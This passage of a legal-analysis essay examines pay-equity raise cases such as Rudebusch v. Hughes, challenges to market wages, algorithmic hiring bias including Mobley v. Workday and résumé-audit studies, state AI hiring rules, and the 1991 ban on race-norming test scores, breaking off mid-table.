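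Three studies of the same University of Minnesota faculty found different pay gaps between men and women. A statistician for the women left out rank and market pay because she thought they reflected discrimination, and she found a gap of between 4.1% and 10.3%. The university's statistician included them and found a statistically insignificant gap of 2%. To settle the women's class action, the two sides compromised on a model with a gap of 6%, and in 1989 a court approved $3 million in raises for women. *Legal Issues and Statistical Approaches to Reverse Pay Discrimination in Higher Education* (Eckes and Toutkoushian, 2006) describes how the university divided the 6%. Every woman received 3%. Another 2.5% on average went to women in proportion to how far their salaries fell below the predicted level, and the last 0.5% went to people who petitioned for more.

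Ian Maitland, a professor, claimed that there was no pay gap to correct. In *Maitland v. University of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Bowman (1998) held that a gap of 6% or 10% might well be a manifest imbalance, but that an insignificant gap of 2% probably would not be. A trial would have to decide between the studies. Court approval of the settlement did not help the university much, because the judge who approved it had written that the evidence of discrimination was uncertain. The university's officials could not claim immunity because they had agreed to the raises knowing that their own study showed no significant gap.

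### Northern Arizona's predicted salaries

In 1993 Northern Arizona University raised the pay of women and minority men. Its president, Eugene Hughes, knew that women had earned over $8,000 a year less than men on average and that minority faculty had earned over $6,700 less than their colleagues. Stephen Chambers, the university's head of institutional research, ran a regression on rank, experience, discipline and tenure status, and compared each person's salary with what it predicted for a similar white man. Hughes spent $207,613 on raises for women and minority men who earned less than predicted. White men who earned less than predicted got none of this money, and neither did anyone who earned more.

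The regression covered 493 people. Of these, 85 women and minority men earned less than their predicted salaries, and so did 192 white men. George Rudebusch and 39 other white men sued the university under Title VII. A larger group, which included women, also sued Hughes himself under the Constitution.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in *Rudebusch v. Hughes* (2002). Writing for the majority, Judge McKeown treated the constitutional claim as one about race and applied strict scrutiny, which the raises failed. After Chambers controlled for rank and the other factors, minority faculty earned only $87 less than white colleagues, a statistically insignificant difference. His regression also left out doctorates and performance, and nobody had offered examples of discriminatory treatment. Hughes did not have to pay damages, because when he acted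 no court had decided how the Constitution applies to raises of this kind. McKeown warned that later officials could not rely on such a flawed study.

She also thought that the 192 white men undercut the evidence of discrimination, because she expected discrimination to leave women and minorities below their predicted salaries and white men above theirs. This is a poor argument because the prediction is an average of white men's pay, so about half of white men will be below it however badly the university treats everyone else. The share of each group below the prediction is more informative. In a partial dissent in *Rudebusch v. Hughes*, Judge Kleinfeld (2002) reported that over half of the white men and about 70% of the women earned less than predicted. This suggests that women were somewhat underpaid, but it doesn't show by how much or why.

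The university did better under Title VII. A jury had found a manifest imbalance, and the men did not contest that on appeal. They argued that the university had violated their rights by refusing to consider them. McKeown disagreed because the men had kept their jobs, their salaries and their chances of promotion. They had not lost a share of any general fund, because Hughes had gathered unused money only to correct the imbalance. McKeown thought the answer might be different if a legislature had voted money for general raises and the university had given it only to women and minorities. The men also had not shown that their own low pay was related to race or sex.

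The remaining question under Title VII was whether the raises were bigger than the imbalance required. The appeals court sent it back to the trial judge, who ruled against the university in 2004. When he turned to damages in *Rudebusch v. Arizona*, Judge Broomfield (2006) had to decide what the men would have earned without the violation, and he used the salaries Chambers had predicted for them. Both sides accepted that the predictions were flawed, but the university had used them to set the raises, and neither side had offered a better method.

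The university had already given white men retroactive raises of at least $1,240 each in 1994. Broomfield thought this was not enough, because it brought them level only with colleagues in their own departments, while the 1993 raises were based on comparisons across the university. In June 2006 the Chronicle of Higher Education's *White, Male Professors in Arizona Win Judgment* reported a $1.4 million award to the 40 men. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rudebusch v. State of Arizona* lists a final amount of $1,601,225 after a February 2007 judgment. The university also had to pay about $329,000 towards the men's legal fees and costs.

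### Why a floor overpays

Raising people to a predicted salary usually costs more than the pay gap it is meant to close. Suppose three men and three women have the same record. The men earn $54,000, $60,000 and $66,000, and the women earn $51,000, $57,000 and $63,000, so the women earn $3,000 less on average. The predicted salary for a man with this record is $60,000. The employer can raise every woman who earns less than $60,000 to that amount, or it can add $3,000 to each woman's pay.

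| | Salaries | Average | Cost of the raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 54, 60, 66 | 60 | |
| Women before any raise | 51, 57, 63 | 57 | |
| Women raised to at least 60 | 60, 60, 63 | 61 | 12 |
| Every woman raised by 3 | 54, 60, 66 | 60 | 9 |

With the floor, women end up 1 ahead of men on average, because the employer raises the pay of women who earn less than predicted but doesn't lower the pay of the woman who earns more. The same rule can create a gap where none existed. If men and women both start at 54, 60 and 66, a floor of 60 for women gives them 60, 60 and 66, which raises their average to 62 while the men's stays at 60.

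In general,

average raise under a floor = average gap + average amount by which women exceed the prediction

where a woman below the prediction counts as exceeding it by zero. In the first case this gives 3 + 1 = 4, and in the second 0 + 2 = 2. The overpayment disappears only if no woman earns more than predicted, and it grows as salaries spread further apart.

Kleinfeld found this problem at Northern Arizona. Chambers had estimated that women earned $751 less than comparable men, but Hughes's raises averaged about $2,400 for women. The gap for minorities was $87, and their raises averaged about $3,000. Kleinfeld concluded that being female was now worth an extra $1,649, and belonging to a minority an extra $2,913. He probably overstated the surplus, because the raise figures appear to be averages over only the people who received raises. If all 85 people below the prediction shared the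 $207,613, they got about $2,440 each. If 70% of women received $2,400, the average over all women was $1,680, which is still more than twice the $751 gap.

His example from the criminal justice department is harder to dismiss. Three assistant professors each earned $33,000. Hughes gave the minority man $3,353, the white woman $2,146 and the white man nothing, although both white professors had more publications and grant money. The damages in 2006 repeated the problem. The university complained that raising white men to their predicted salaries would put them about $1,207 above comparable white women. Broomfield accepted that this might leave women worse off, but said his task was to compensate the men who had sued.

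Northern Illinois ran the same risk. To check the $150,000 figure, Brogan predicted each woman's pay as if she were a man and added up the shortfalls, counting only women who earned less than predicted. That total exceeds the net gap if some women earn more than predicted. Her later tests found no significant difference between men and women, so a large overpayment is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

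Eckes and Toutkoushian prefer an equal raise for every woman. Toutkoushian was also the men's expert witness on damages in the Arizona case. The two studied 889 men and 439 women at one large public university, where men earned $13,046 more on average, but only $1,854 more after controls for rank, experience, department and similar factors. Giving each woman $1,854 would have cost about $814,000 a year. Men also have less reason to object to this method. If the employer applied it to them, they would get nothing, because the average man already earns what the men's formula predicts. With a floor, which raises only the women paid below their predicted level, about half the men can say that the same rule would have given them a raise.

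But an equal raise gives every woman the same amount, however much she was underpaid. In the example, the woman on 63 gets 3 although she already earns more than predicted, and the woman on 51 also gets 3, even if a hostile manager lowered her pay by 9. Eckes and Toutkoushian describe a compromise in which each woman receives the difference between the pay that the men's and women's formulas predict for her record. At the university they studied, the men's formula adds about $24,300 for being a full professor and the women's adds about $18,200, so senior women would gain more than junior ones. This method still relies on group averages, which the Supreme Court refused to accept in *Manhart* as a reason for treating individuals differently.

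### Reviewing men as well

An employer can avoid most of these disputes by including men in the process. McKeown noted that Arizona State University, under the same pressure as Northern Arizona, had considered individual claims from all faculty paid less than their predicted salaries. Minnesota's settlement also let any academic, male or female, ask for more pay, though Maitland never did.

If the employer in the example applies the floor of 60 to everyone, the men earn 60, 60 and 66 and the women earn 60, 60 and 63. The gap falls from 3 to 1, and the raises cost 18, twice as much as the equal raise for women. Fairchild's objection that including men preserves the gap is only partly right, since a floor helps whichever group has more people far below it. But next year's regression will predict 62 for a man with this record, and four of the six people will earn less than that. A lower floor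 of 55 would cost only 5, but it would reduce the gap only to 2.

The better method is to use the prediction to choose whose pay to examine, then look for the reason each person is paid that amount. A reviewer might find that one man earns little because he publishes little, and that one woman earns little because a manager misjudged her experience when she joined. The employer raises her pay to correct the mistake and leaves his unchanged. It would also raise the pay of a man with her history. This takes time, and reviewers may repeat the bias they are looking for, but no one receives a raise because of their sex.

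Google's review shows that a company may find underpaid men when it looks for gaps in both directions. The New York Times reported in March 2019 that Google had given $9.7 million in extra pay to 10,677 employees, and that men, who were about 69% of the workforce, received a higher percentage of the money. In one large group of software engineers, managers had used their discretionary funds more often for women. But a company can check for gaps in both directions and still take sex into account when it raises pay. If Google raised only men's pay in that group, a woman there with equally low pay would have the same complaint as the man on $54,000.

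The review also compared people within the same job level, so it could not show whether Google had hired women at lower levels than equally qualified men. Job level is a tainted control here, as rank was for Northern Arizona. Women who had sued Google made this complaint about hiring levels, among others, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $118 million to settle the case for about 15,500 women.

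DCI Consulting's *University Ordered to Pay $1.4M to White Male Professors Denied Raises* called pay reviews of this kind a "potential minefield" for employers. Employers still have good reason to check for unexplained shortfalls, because a woman with one can sue whether or not her employer has looked for it.

### Suing over market wages

Employers often blame pay gaps on the market, and in 1985 a federal appeals court refused to let employees challenge market-based pay for its disparate impact. The State of Washington set salaries by surveying about 2,700 employers every two years. In 1974 it hired a consultant to score state jobs for knowledge and skills, mental demands, accountability and working conditions, up to 600 points. Jobs in which at least 70% of the staff were women paid about 20% less than mostly male jobs with similar scores. Two unions sued for about 15,500 employees, asking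 for equal pay for jobs of equal worth. The trial judge ordered this, with back pay.

Judge Kennedy, who later wrote *Ricci* as a Supreme Court justice, reversed that decision in *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees v. State of Washington* (1985). He held that disparate-impact law covers specific and clearly delineated practices such as a height rule or a diploma requirement, whereas Washington's salaries came out of surveys, hearings, budgets and legislation that responded to supply and demand. He also found no intentional discrimination, because the state had not created the gap and had not chosen market rates in order to harm women. He wrote that Title VII does not oblige an employer "to eliminate an economic inequality that it did not create".

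His first reason is questionable, since "pay the surveyed rate" is arguably as specific a rule as "hire only high school graduates". He had a stronger argument from the history of the Equal Pay Act. In 1963 Congress considered requiring equal pay for comparable work but required it only for equal work. A ruling for the unions would have made judges decide what every job in the state was worth. Washington's legislature had meanwhile adopted its own comparable-worth plan, to take effect over ten years, and the parties settled before the full Ninth Circuit could reconsider the case.

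In 1991 Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular employment practice, so broad challenges to market wages still usually fail. But an employee may be able to challenge a specific way an employer responds to the market. Jennifer Freyd, a psychology professor at the University of Oregon, found that four male colleagues of similar rank earned between $14,000 and $42,000 a year more than she did. The university gave retention raises to professors whom other universities tried to recruit. About half the department's faculty were women, but women were involved in only four of its 20 retention negotiations from 2006 to 2016, and in only one of the successful ones. An economist working for Freyd found that female full professors earned about $15,000 less than men, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for retention raises.

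Bybee held that Freyd's disparate-impact claim could go ahead. She challenged one practice, giving retention raises without also raising the pay of colleagues of comparable merit and seniority. Her claim of intentional discrimination failed. The remedy she proposed would cost money, but the university could apply it to men and women on the same terms.

The last-salary rule in the running example is also one identifiable practice, so the Washington case, *AFSCME*, would not protect the employer. The rule might not provide a defence under the Equal Pay Act either. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held in *Rizo v. Yovino* that a "factor other than sex" must be related to the job and that an employee's previous pay is not. It is also not enough for an employer to mention the market. Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026) describes a university that called the pay gap between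 two professors "market-based". The court rejected this explanation because the university had no credible evidence of what the market was when it hired them.

### The older cases after 2023

The Supreme Court has never ruled on a raise to a predicted salary, so the five appeals decisions still guide lower courts. But two recent Supreme Court rulings have made it easier for a man who doesn't get such a raise to start a discrimination case. Since *Muldrow* in 2024, he doesn't have to show that the harm was significant, and since *Ames* in 2025, courts can't require extra evidence from him just because he belongs to a majority group.

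Public employers that raise pay by race are in the weakest legal position. *Rudebusch* already required evidence of actual discrimination, and the Supreme Court's 2023 Harvard admissions decision makes it even harder to rely on a statistical gap. A university president who gave raises like Hughes's today could hardly claim that the law was unclear. Raises by sex face a less strict constitutional test, but *Maitland* shows that they too can fail if the employer can't prove a conspicuous gap.

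The Title VII parts of *Smith*, *Maitland* and *Rudebusch* all depend on *Weber* and *Johnson*, which only the Supreme Court can overrule. Judge Luttig questioned *Johnson* in 1996. All three cases also came before *Ricci* in 2009, so an employer that gives money to selected people, as the New York school board gave them seniority, may now need a strong basis in evidence and not just a manifest imbalance. Employers can also no longer rely on the 1965 presidential order that required federal contractors to run affirmative action programmes, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Northern Illinois and Northern Arizona had acted under that order, and the Labor Department confirmed in a letter that Northern Arizona's raises complied.

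*Ende* has held up better because it treats a raise as repayment rather than a preference. That reasoning also matters under Title VII, which lets an employer pay men and women differently if the Equal Pay Act allows the difference. Title VII has no such rule for race. The Ninth Circuit's limit to job-related factors in *Rizo* causes some difficulty, because compensation for past discrimination is not obviously job-related. But an employer that has underpaid a woman in breach of the Equal Pay Act already owes her the money, and it would be odd if paying the debt gave her male colleagues a claim.

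This defence covers only women whom the employer actually underpaid. The evidence in *Ende* was unusually favourable to the university because the men had accepted that it discriminated and had not challenged its statistics. An employer today should expect a challenge on both points. It would need to compare the starting offer, raises and promotions of the woman on $54,000 with those of men hired at about the same time. If her file shows that a manager offered her $3,000 less than a man with the same record, the employer can repay that amount and any later raises she lost because of it. Without such evidence, a predicted salary of $60,000 is a weak reason to give her a $6,000 raise and refuse the same raise to the man.

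## Applying the two doctrines to algorithms

The universities used formulas to correct pay decisions that people had already made. Many employers now use them earlier, to decide which job applicants a recruiter sees. The formula, which researchers call a model, usually comes from machine learning, in which a program finds which features of past cases go with a good result and applies the pattern to new people.

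### How a model learns a disparity

Suppose an employer has 1,000 employees, half of them women. They all do their jobs equally well and deserve a rating of 70, but managers take five points off every woman's rating. Women make up 200 of the 250 employees who have had a career break and 300 of the other 750. The employer trains a model to predict ratings from résumés, without including sex as an input.

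Employees with a career break have an average rating of 70 − 0.8 × 5 = 66, and the others average 70 − 0.4 × 5 = 68. The model therefore predicts a rating two points lower for people with a break, although a break makes no difference to anyone's work. Then 1,000 people with the same mix of sexes and career breaks apply, and the employer interviews everyone with a predicted rating of at least 67. It interviews 450 of the 500 men (90%) and 300 of the 500 women (60%), so the adverse impact ratio is 0.67.

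Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described the main causes of such disparities in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), still the usual starting point for lawyers. In this example, the labels (the past results that the model learns to predict) are biased, and the career break is a proxy for sex.

Unrepresentative data can also cause a disparity. Suppose each year out of work lowers performance by four points among men but has no effect among women, who mostly took the time to look after children. If the employer's records cover 900 men and 100 women with similar career gaps, a regression will estimate a drop of about 3.6 points a year. It will then lower the predicted score of a woman with a three-year gap by nearly 11 points, even though the gap has no effect on her work.

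Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected for that word, but they could not be sure the tool wouldn't use other signals of gender, and Amazon gave up the project.

An accurate model can still produce disparities. If a delivery firm needs people with a lorry licence, and twice as many men as women hold one, the model will favour men.

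### Disparate treatment, disparate impact or neither

| Why the model favours men | Disparate treatment? | Disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer lets scores depend on each applicant's sex | Yes | Possibly as well |
| The employer penalises career breaks in order to exclude women | Yes | Possibly as well |
| Biased ratings taught the model to penalise career breaks | Usually not, though the ratings themselves were | Yes, unless the employer can justify the model |
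| The records cover too few women | Usually not | Yes, unless the employer can justify the model |
| More men hold a licence that the job requires | No | No, because the requirement is justified |

Barocas and Selbst called the second practice masking. The recruiter who rejects one school's graduates because nearly all of them are Black does much the same thing, but a model makes the purpose easier to hide.

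The third row is the most disputed. The career break helps to predict ratings only because it indicates sex. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that when a company withholds a predictive trait from a model, the model will routinely find substitutes if it has enough data. But nobody at the firm chose to use the career break because it would harm women, so under *Feeney* a claimant would struggle to prove a discriminatory purpose.

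British law may be stricter, since it does not require intention. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that courts should treat some learned proxies as direct discrimination, as the House of Lords treated the pension age in *James*. Their argument is strongest for a proxy that matches the trait almost exactly, such as attendance at a women's college. It is weaker for the career break, because 50 of the 250 people who had one are men.

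Companies often answer complaints by saying that their software ignores protected traits. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday, a software company, saying its recruiting technology "looks only at job qualifications". Even if that is true, it addresses only the first row of the table. The model in the example never received anyone's sex, yet its adverse impact ratio is still 0.67. Had the employer included sex, the model would have learned to subtract five points for being a woman and none for a career break. Leaving sex out replaced an open penalty on all women with a hidden one on people who took a break, including some men.

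Deleting the trait does not rule out disparate treatment either, because the employer may have chosen proxies for it on purpose. Removing the trait is also difficult when a language model reads the whole résumé, since the applicant's name, college and clubs can all indicate it.

### What a claimant has to prove

In *Wal-Mart*, thousands of managers had used discretion over pay and promotion, and the Supreme Court found no common practice linking the women's claims. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms remove this obstacle, so disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits human judgment. An algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, which makes its disparities easier to measure. Anyone with access can rerun it with altered inputs and see what changes. They call an algorithm "flat", meaning it is a single process and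 not a mixture of rules, moods and prejudices.

Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its results, but nobody can directly observe a manager's reasoning either. At the first step of a disparate-impact case, a claimant only has to show what results a practice produces, not how it works internally.

Earlier scholars were more pessimistic. The law professor Pauline Kim wrote in 2017 that the doctrine was "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring, and Ifeoma Ajunwa warned in 2021 that trade secrets would obstruct claimants. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler concede that successful lawsuits have been scarce, but blame a lack of information rather than the law. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, giving regulators a right to audit, and making companies report outcomes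 by group. They model the reports on the annual staffing figures that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop collecting.

They are right about the first step if a claimant can get the data. But a commercial product may not be one uniform practice, because each employer may turn on different features, set its own cut-off and let recruiters override the score.

**Business necessity.** The employer or vendor must then prove that the model is job related. Barocas and Selbst's main worry was that this would be too easy. A company builds a model to predict some measure of performance, so a study comparing scores with that measure will usually find a correlation. In the example, applicants with high scores would get better ratings, but only because managers underrate women.

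The claimant's best response is to challenge the ratings. In *Albemarle*, the paper mill case, the Supreme Court rejected the company's study of its tests partly because supervisors had ranked workers by a vague standard, so no one could tell what they had judged.

Kim and Eisler would also make the company explain why these particular features and weights are necessary, which a company that cannot interpret its own model would struggle to do. Their proposal is sensible, but the law does not clearly require it, because a criterion-related study can validate a test without explaining why it works. Claimants can more safely argue that the model must suit the particular job, so a vendor that validated its scores on sales staff has not shown that the scores work for nurses.

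If the company justifies its model, the claimant can propose a less discriminatory one. Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that such a model will often exist, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. In the example, dropping the career break from the model's inputs gives everyone a predicted rating of 67.5. This removes the gap, and the employer loses only the ability to predict whom managers will underrate.

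In practice, a model that selects men and women at more similar rates may be slightly less accurate. Suppose an employer's current model is right about 80.0% of applicants and selects 50% of men and 35% of women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. Another model is right about 79.8% and selects 48% of men and 41% of women, a ratio of 0.85. The second model makes two more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Courts have not settled whether the employer must accept those extra mistakes, and the Office of Legal Counsel's view would favour the employer.

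The first gap between research and legal practice that Chien and colleagues identify is finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm. A claimant's expert needs the applicants' records to find one. If the expert tries 1,000 models on the same records, some will have a small disparity by chance, so the expert should also test the best one on new applicants. Whether an employer may use race or sex in its own search for such a model is a separate question.

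### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case shows how important access to evidence is. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort job applications. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024. She found that his own rejections did not show a broad disparity and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

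In July 2024 she dismissed the revised version's claims of intentional discrimination but let its disparate impact claims go ahead. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that she relied on the number of rejections, their timing (one came within an hour of his application) and the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that she held it could be liable as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

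The number of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: over 356 million applications through Workday and over 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. But many people apply for 100 jobs, and some candidates are much weaker than others, so some would be rejected 100 times even without discrimination. The plaintiffs also point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which may have revealed his race to the software.

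In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have since joined. She described Workday's use of its recommendation system as a "unified policy", a phrase Kim and Eisler cite as evidence that an algorithm supplies the practice missing in *Wal-Mart*. However, the ruling was preliminary, and Mobley had only a "low bar" to meet, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted.

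The judges made several important rulings in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In July she refused to let Workday appeal at once, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.
- On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also held that Workday could not be made to produce its customers' applicant data, because under its contracts the customers own the data, CDF Labor Law (2026) explained.
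- On 22 June, Lin let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part*, report that she held Workday directly liable in principle for its own part in hiring decisions. She also accepted a disability claim alleging that software can penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave.

The May ruling exposes a weakness in Kim and Eisler's argument. Workday's software may be easy to test in principle, but the plaintiffs can't get Workday's tests from the company and would have to ask its customers for the applicant records.

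On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also contends that there is no evidence its software scored most of the 15,000, and that in their statements the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used one of the features and at nearly 500 that did not.

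That comparison doesn't show that the features are fair, because it doesn't measure how often employers rejected older or Black applicants. The point about customers is more serious. If a feature works differently at each employer, a court will certainly have to examine its justification one kind of job at a time, and may have to examine its effects that way too. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

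### Swapping a name

Outsiders can test a company's software without seeing its records. In a counterfactual audit, a researcher submits the same résumé twice, changing only the name or a stated trait, and compares the scores. The researcher can also assign names at random to many résumés, so the groups have the same qualifications on average.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 résumés with random names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but Black men lower than equally qualified white men. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

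The legal meaning of a three-point gap in pass rates depends on how selective the employer is. If 30% of white men and 27% of Black men pass the screening, the adverse impact ratio is 0.90. If 10% and 7% pass, it is 0.70. In either case, a rejected candidate who would have passed under another name has lost the job opportunity because of race.

The direction of the bias can also change. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to the hiring task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Several leading models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the bias. The models also inferred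 race from clues such as the college on a résumé. Companies replace their models every few months, so results from 2025 may not hold for the software employers use now. An employer would need to repeat the test with its own model version and instructions.

A name swap fits the but-for test well, because if the score changes, the software is responding to the name. Names also suggest age and social class, so a careful audit uses many of them. But disparate treatment also requires intent, and an employer may not know how its software reacts to names. An employer that saw the audit and kept using the software unchanged would find it much harder to deny intent.

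The test can miss a large disparate impact. In the career-break example, changing the name from Emily to Greg leaves the predicted rating at 66, because the model ignores names. The model passes the test but rejects 40% of women and 10% of men.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) goes further by changing the close proxies as well as the trait. The method resets both to the values of the advantaged group, scores the person again and flags the case if the decision changes. Barach tested it on census data in which 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, treating a high income as a successful application. Reviewing 5% of the decisions uncovered 55% of the people who had missed a favourable result because of their traits or proxies, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

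The method makes better use of a human reviewer's time, but it counts a decision as biased if resetting the listed features changes it, so it can't check whether the list is right. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the adverse impact ratio substantially without reaching the legal threshold, because features that Barach classed as merit, including education and weekly hours, also carried information about the protected traits. Whether an employer may rely on those features is a question for the business-necessity stage.

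### State and city rules

As federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact, states have begun to apply it to automated decisions themselves. These are some of the main rules.

| Place | In force since | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year |
| California | October 2025 | Applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and requires employers to keep the data for four years |
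| New Jersey | December 2025 | Sets out how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated tools |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |

The Connecticut provision that Mills (2026) describes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* rejects an employer's defense that the software is to blame, but it does not by itself make a disparity unlawful.

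Under the California employment rules, a court may consider whether a company tested for bias and what it found. A company that wants credit for its testing may therefore have to reveal results it would otherwise keep privileged. California's privacy regulations require risk assessments for some automated processing, but Kim and Eisler note that companies need not routinely file their outcomes by group.

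Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Lawmakers postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 while they argued over changes. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Employers in Colorado should check which version, if any, now applies.

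New York City's law is the oldest of these rules, and its record is poor. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, and can face penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. In the state comptroller's audit of December 2025, auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

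## Adjusting an algorithm's scores or decisions by group

To improve its hiring tool's impact ratio, an employer has to change the model or how it uses the scores. The most direct method is to rank applicants only against members of their own group, as the federal government did with a job test for about a decade.

### The Employment Service's percentile scores

The US Employment Service, which matches job seekers with employers, began using the General Aptitude Test Battery in 1947. In 1981 it began giving the test to every applicant and devised a percentile system so that employers would hire more Black and Latino workers, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy" (1991).

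The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) describes the method. Staff turned each applicant's results into a score for each of five job families. They then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both ranked at the 70th percentile. The Service referred people to employers in order of percentile, and employers did not see which group an applicant had been compared with.

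The National Academies committee considered a minority group whose average score was 0.9 standard deviations below the majority's. It calculated that if the Service referred 20% of majority applicants, ranking by raw score would refer only 4% of minority applicants, while ranking by percentile within each group would refer 20%. Using within-group percentiles would lower the correlation between scores and later job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20.

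The loss was small because the test was a weak predictor, and the errors of a weak test fall mostly on the lower-scoring group. Among 136 employed carpenters, 11 of the 71 good white carpenters (15%) failed the test, compared with 8 of the 16 good Black carpenters (50%). But the test was not biased against Black workers in the usual statistical sense, because half of the white carpenters who failed were good at the job, compared with only a quarter of the Black carpenters who failed.

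The committee also considered an adjustment that corrects only for the test's weakness:

points added = (1 − r²) × gap between the groups' average scores

where r is the correlation between scores and job performance. At r = 0.3 this adds 91% of the gap, at r = 0.8 it adds 36%, and a perfect test would need no adjustment. The committee recommended that the Service keep some form of score adjustment.

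The Justice Department had called the system reverse discrimination in 1986 and asked the Service to end it. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, also rejected the scientific case for it. She argued that valid, unbiased tests often produce disparate impact when groups differ in job-related skills. Both sides could accept the carpenters' figures. They disagreed about who should bear the errors of a weak test, a question that can't be settled with statistics.

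### The ban of 1991

Congress ended the practice with subsection (l) of Title VII's main section. Under it, employers selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs "or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The subsection has no exception for good business reasons or affirmative action. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while a field test predicts it well for the others but not for white firefighters. Even then, the city may not weight the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else. Courts have been more lenient with physical tests, accepting a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women on the reasoning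 that the two are equally demanding.

Bent asks whether a machine-learning model is an "employment related test" and so covered by the ban. A program that scores a questionnaire looks like one, and a program that reads résumés less so, though both rank candidates for the same purpose. It is also unclear whether an employer alters anyone's results if it uses race or sex only while building a model and then applies one formula to everybody. The ban does not cover pay, loans, housing or advertising, where other laws apply.

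### Five ways to change who is selected

Suppose four men and four women apply for four interviews, and the employer has a test mark for each that fairly measures ability. As in the earlier career-break example, the employer's model learned from ratings in which managers had marked women down, so it takes four points off anyone who has had a break. Bold figures show who gets an interview.

| Applicant | Test mark | Career break | Original score | Women raised by 7 | Sex used only in training | Another accurate model | Average of both sexes |
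|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 90 | No | **90** | **90** | **90** | **86** | **85** |
| Ben | 86 | No | **86** | **86** | **86** | 79 | **81** |
| Carl | 84 | No | **84** | 84 | 84 | **82** | **79** |
| David | 78 | Yes | 74 | 74 | 83 | 74 | 73 |
| Emma | 81 | No | **81** | **88** | 81 | **84** | 76 |
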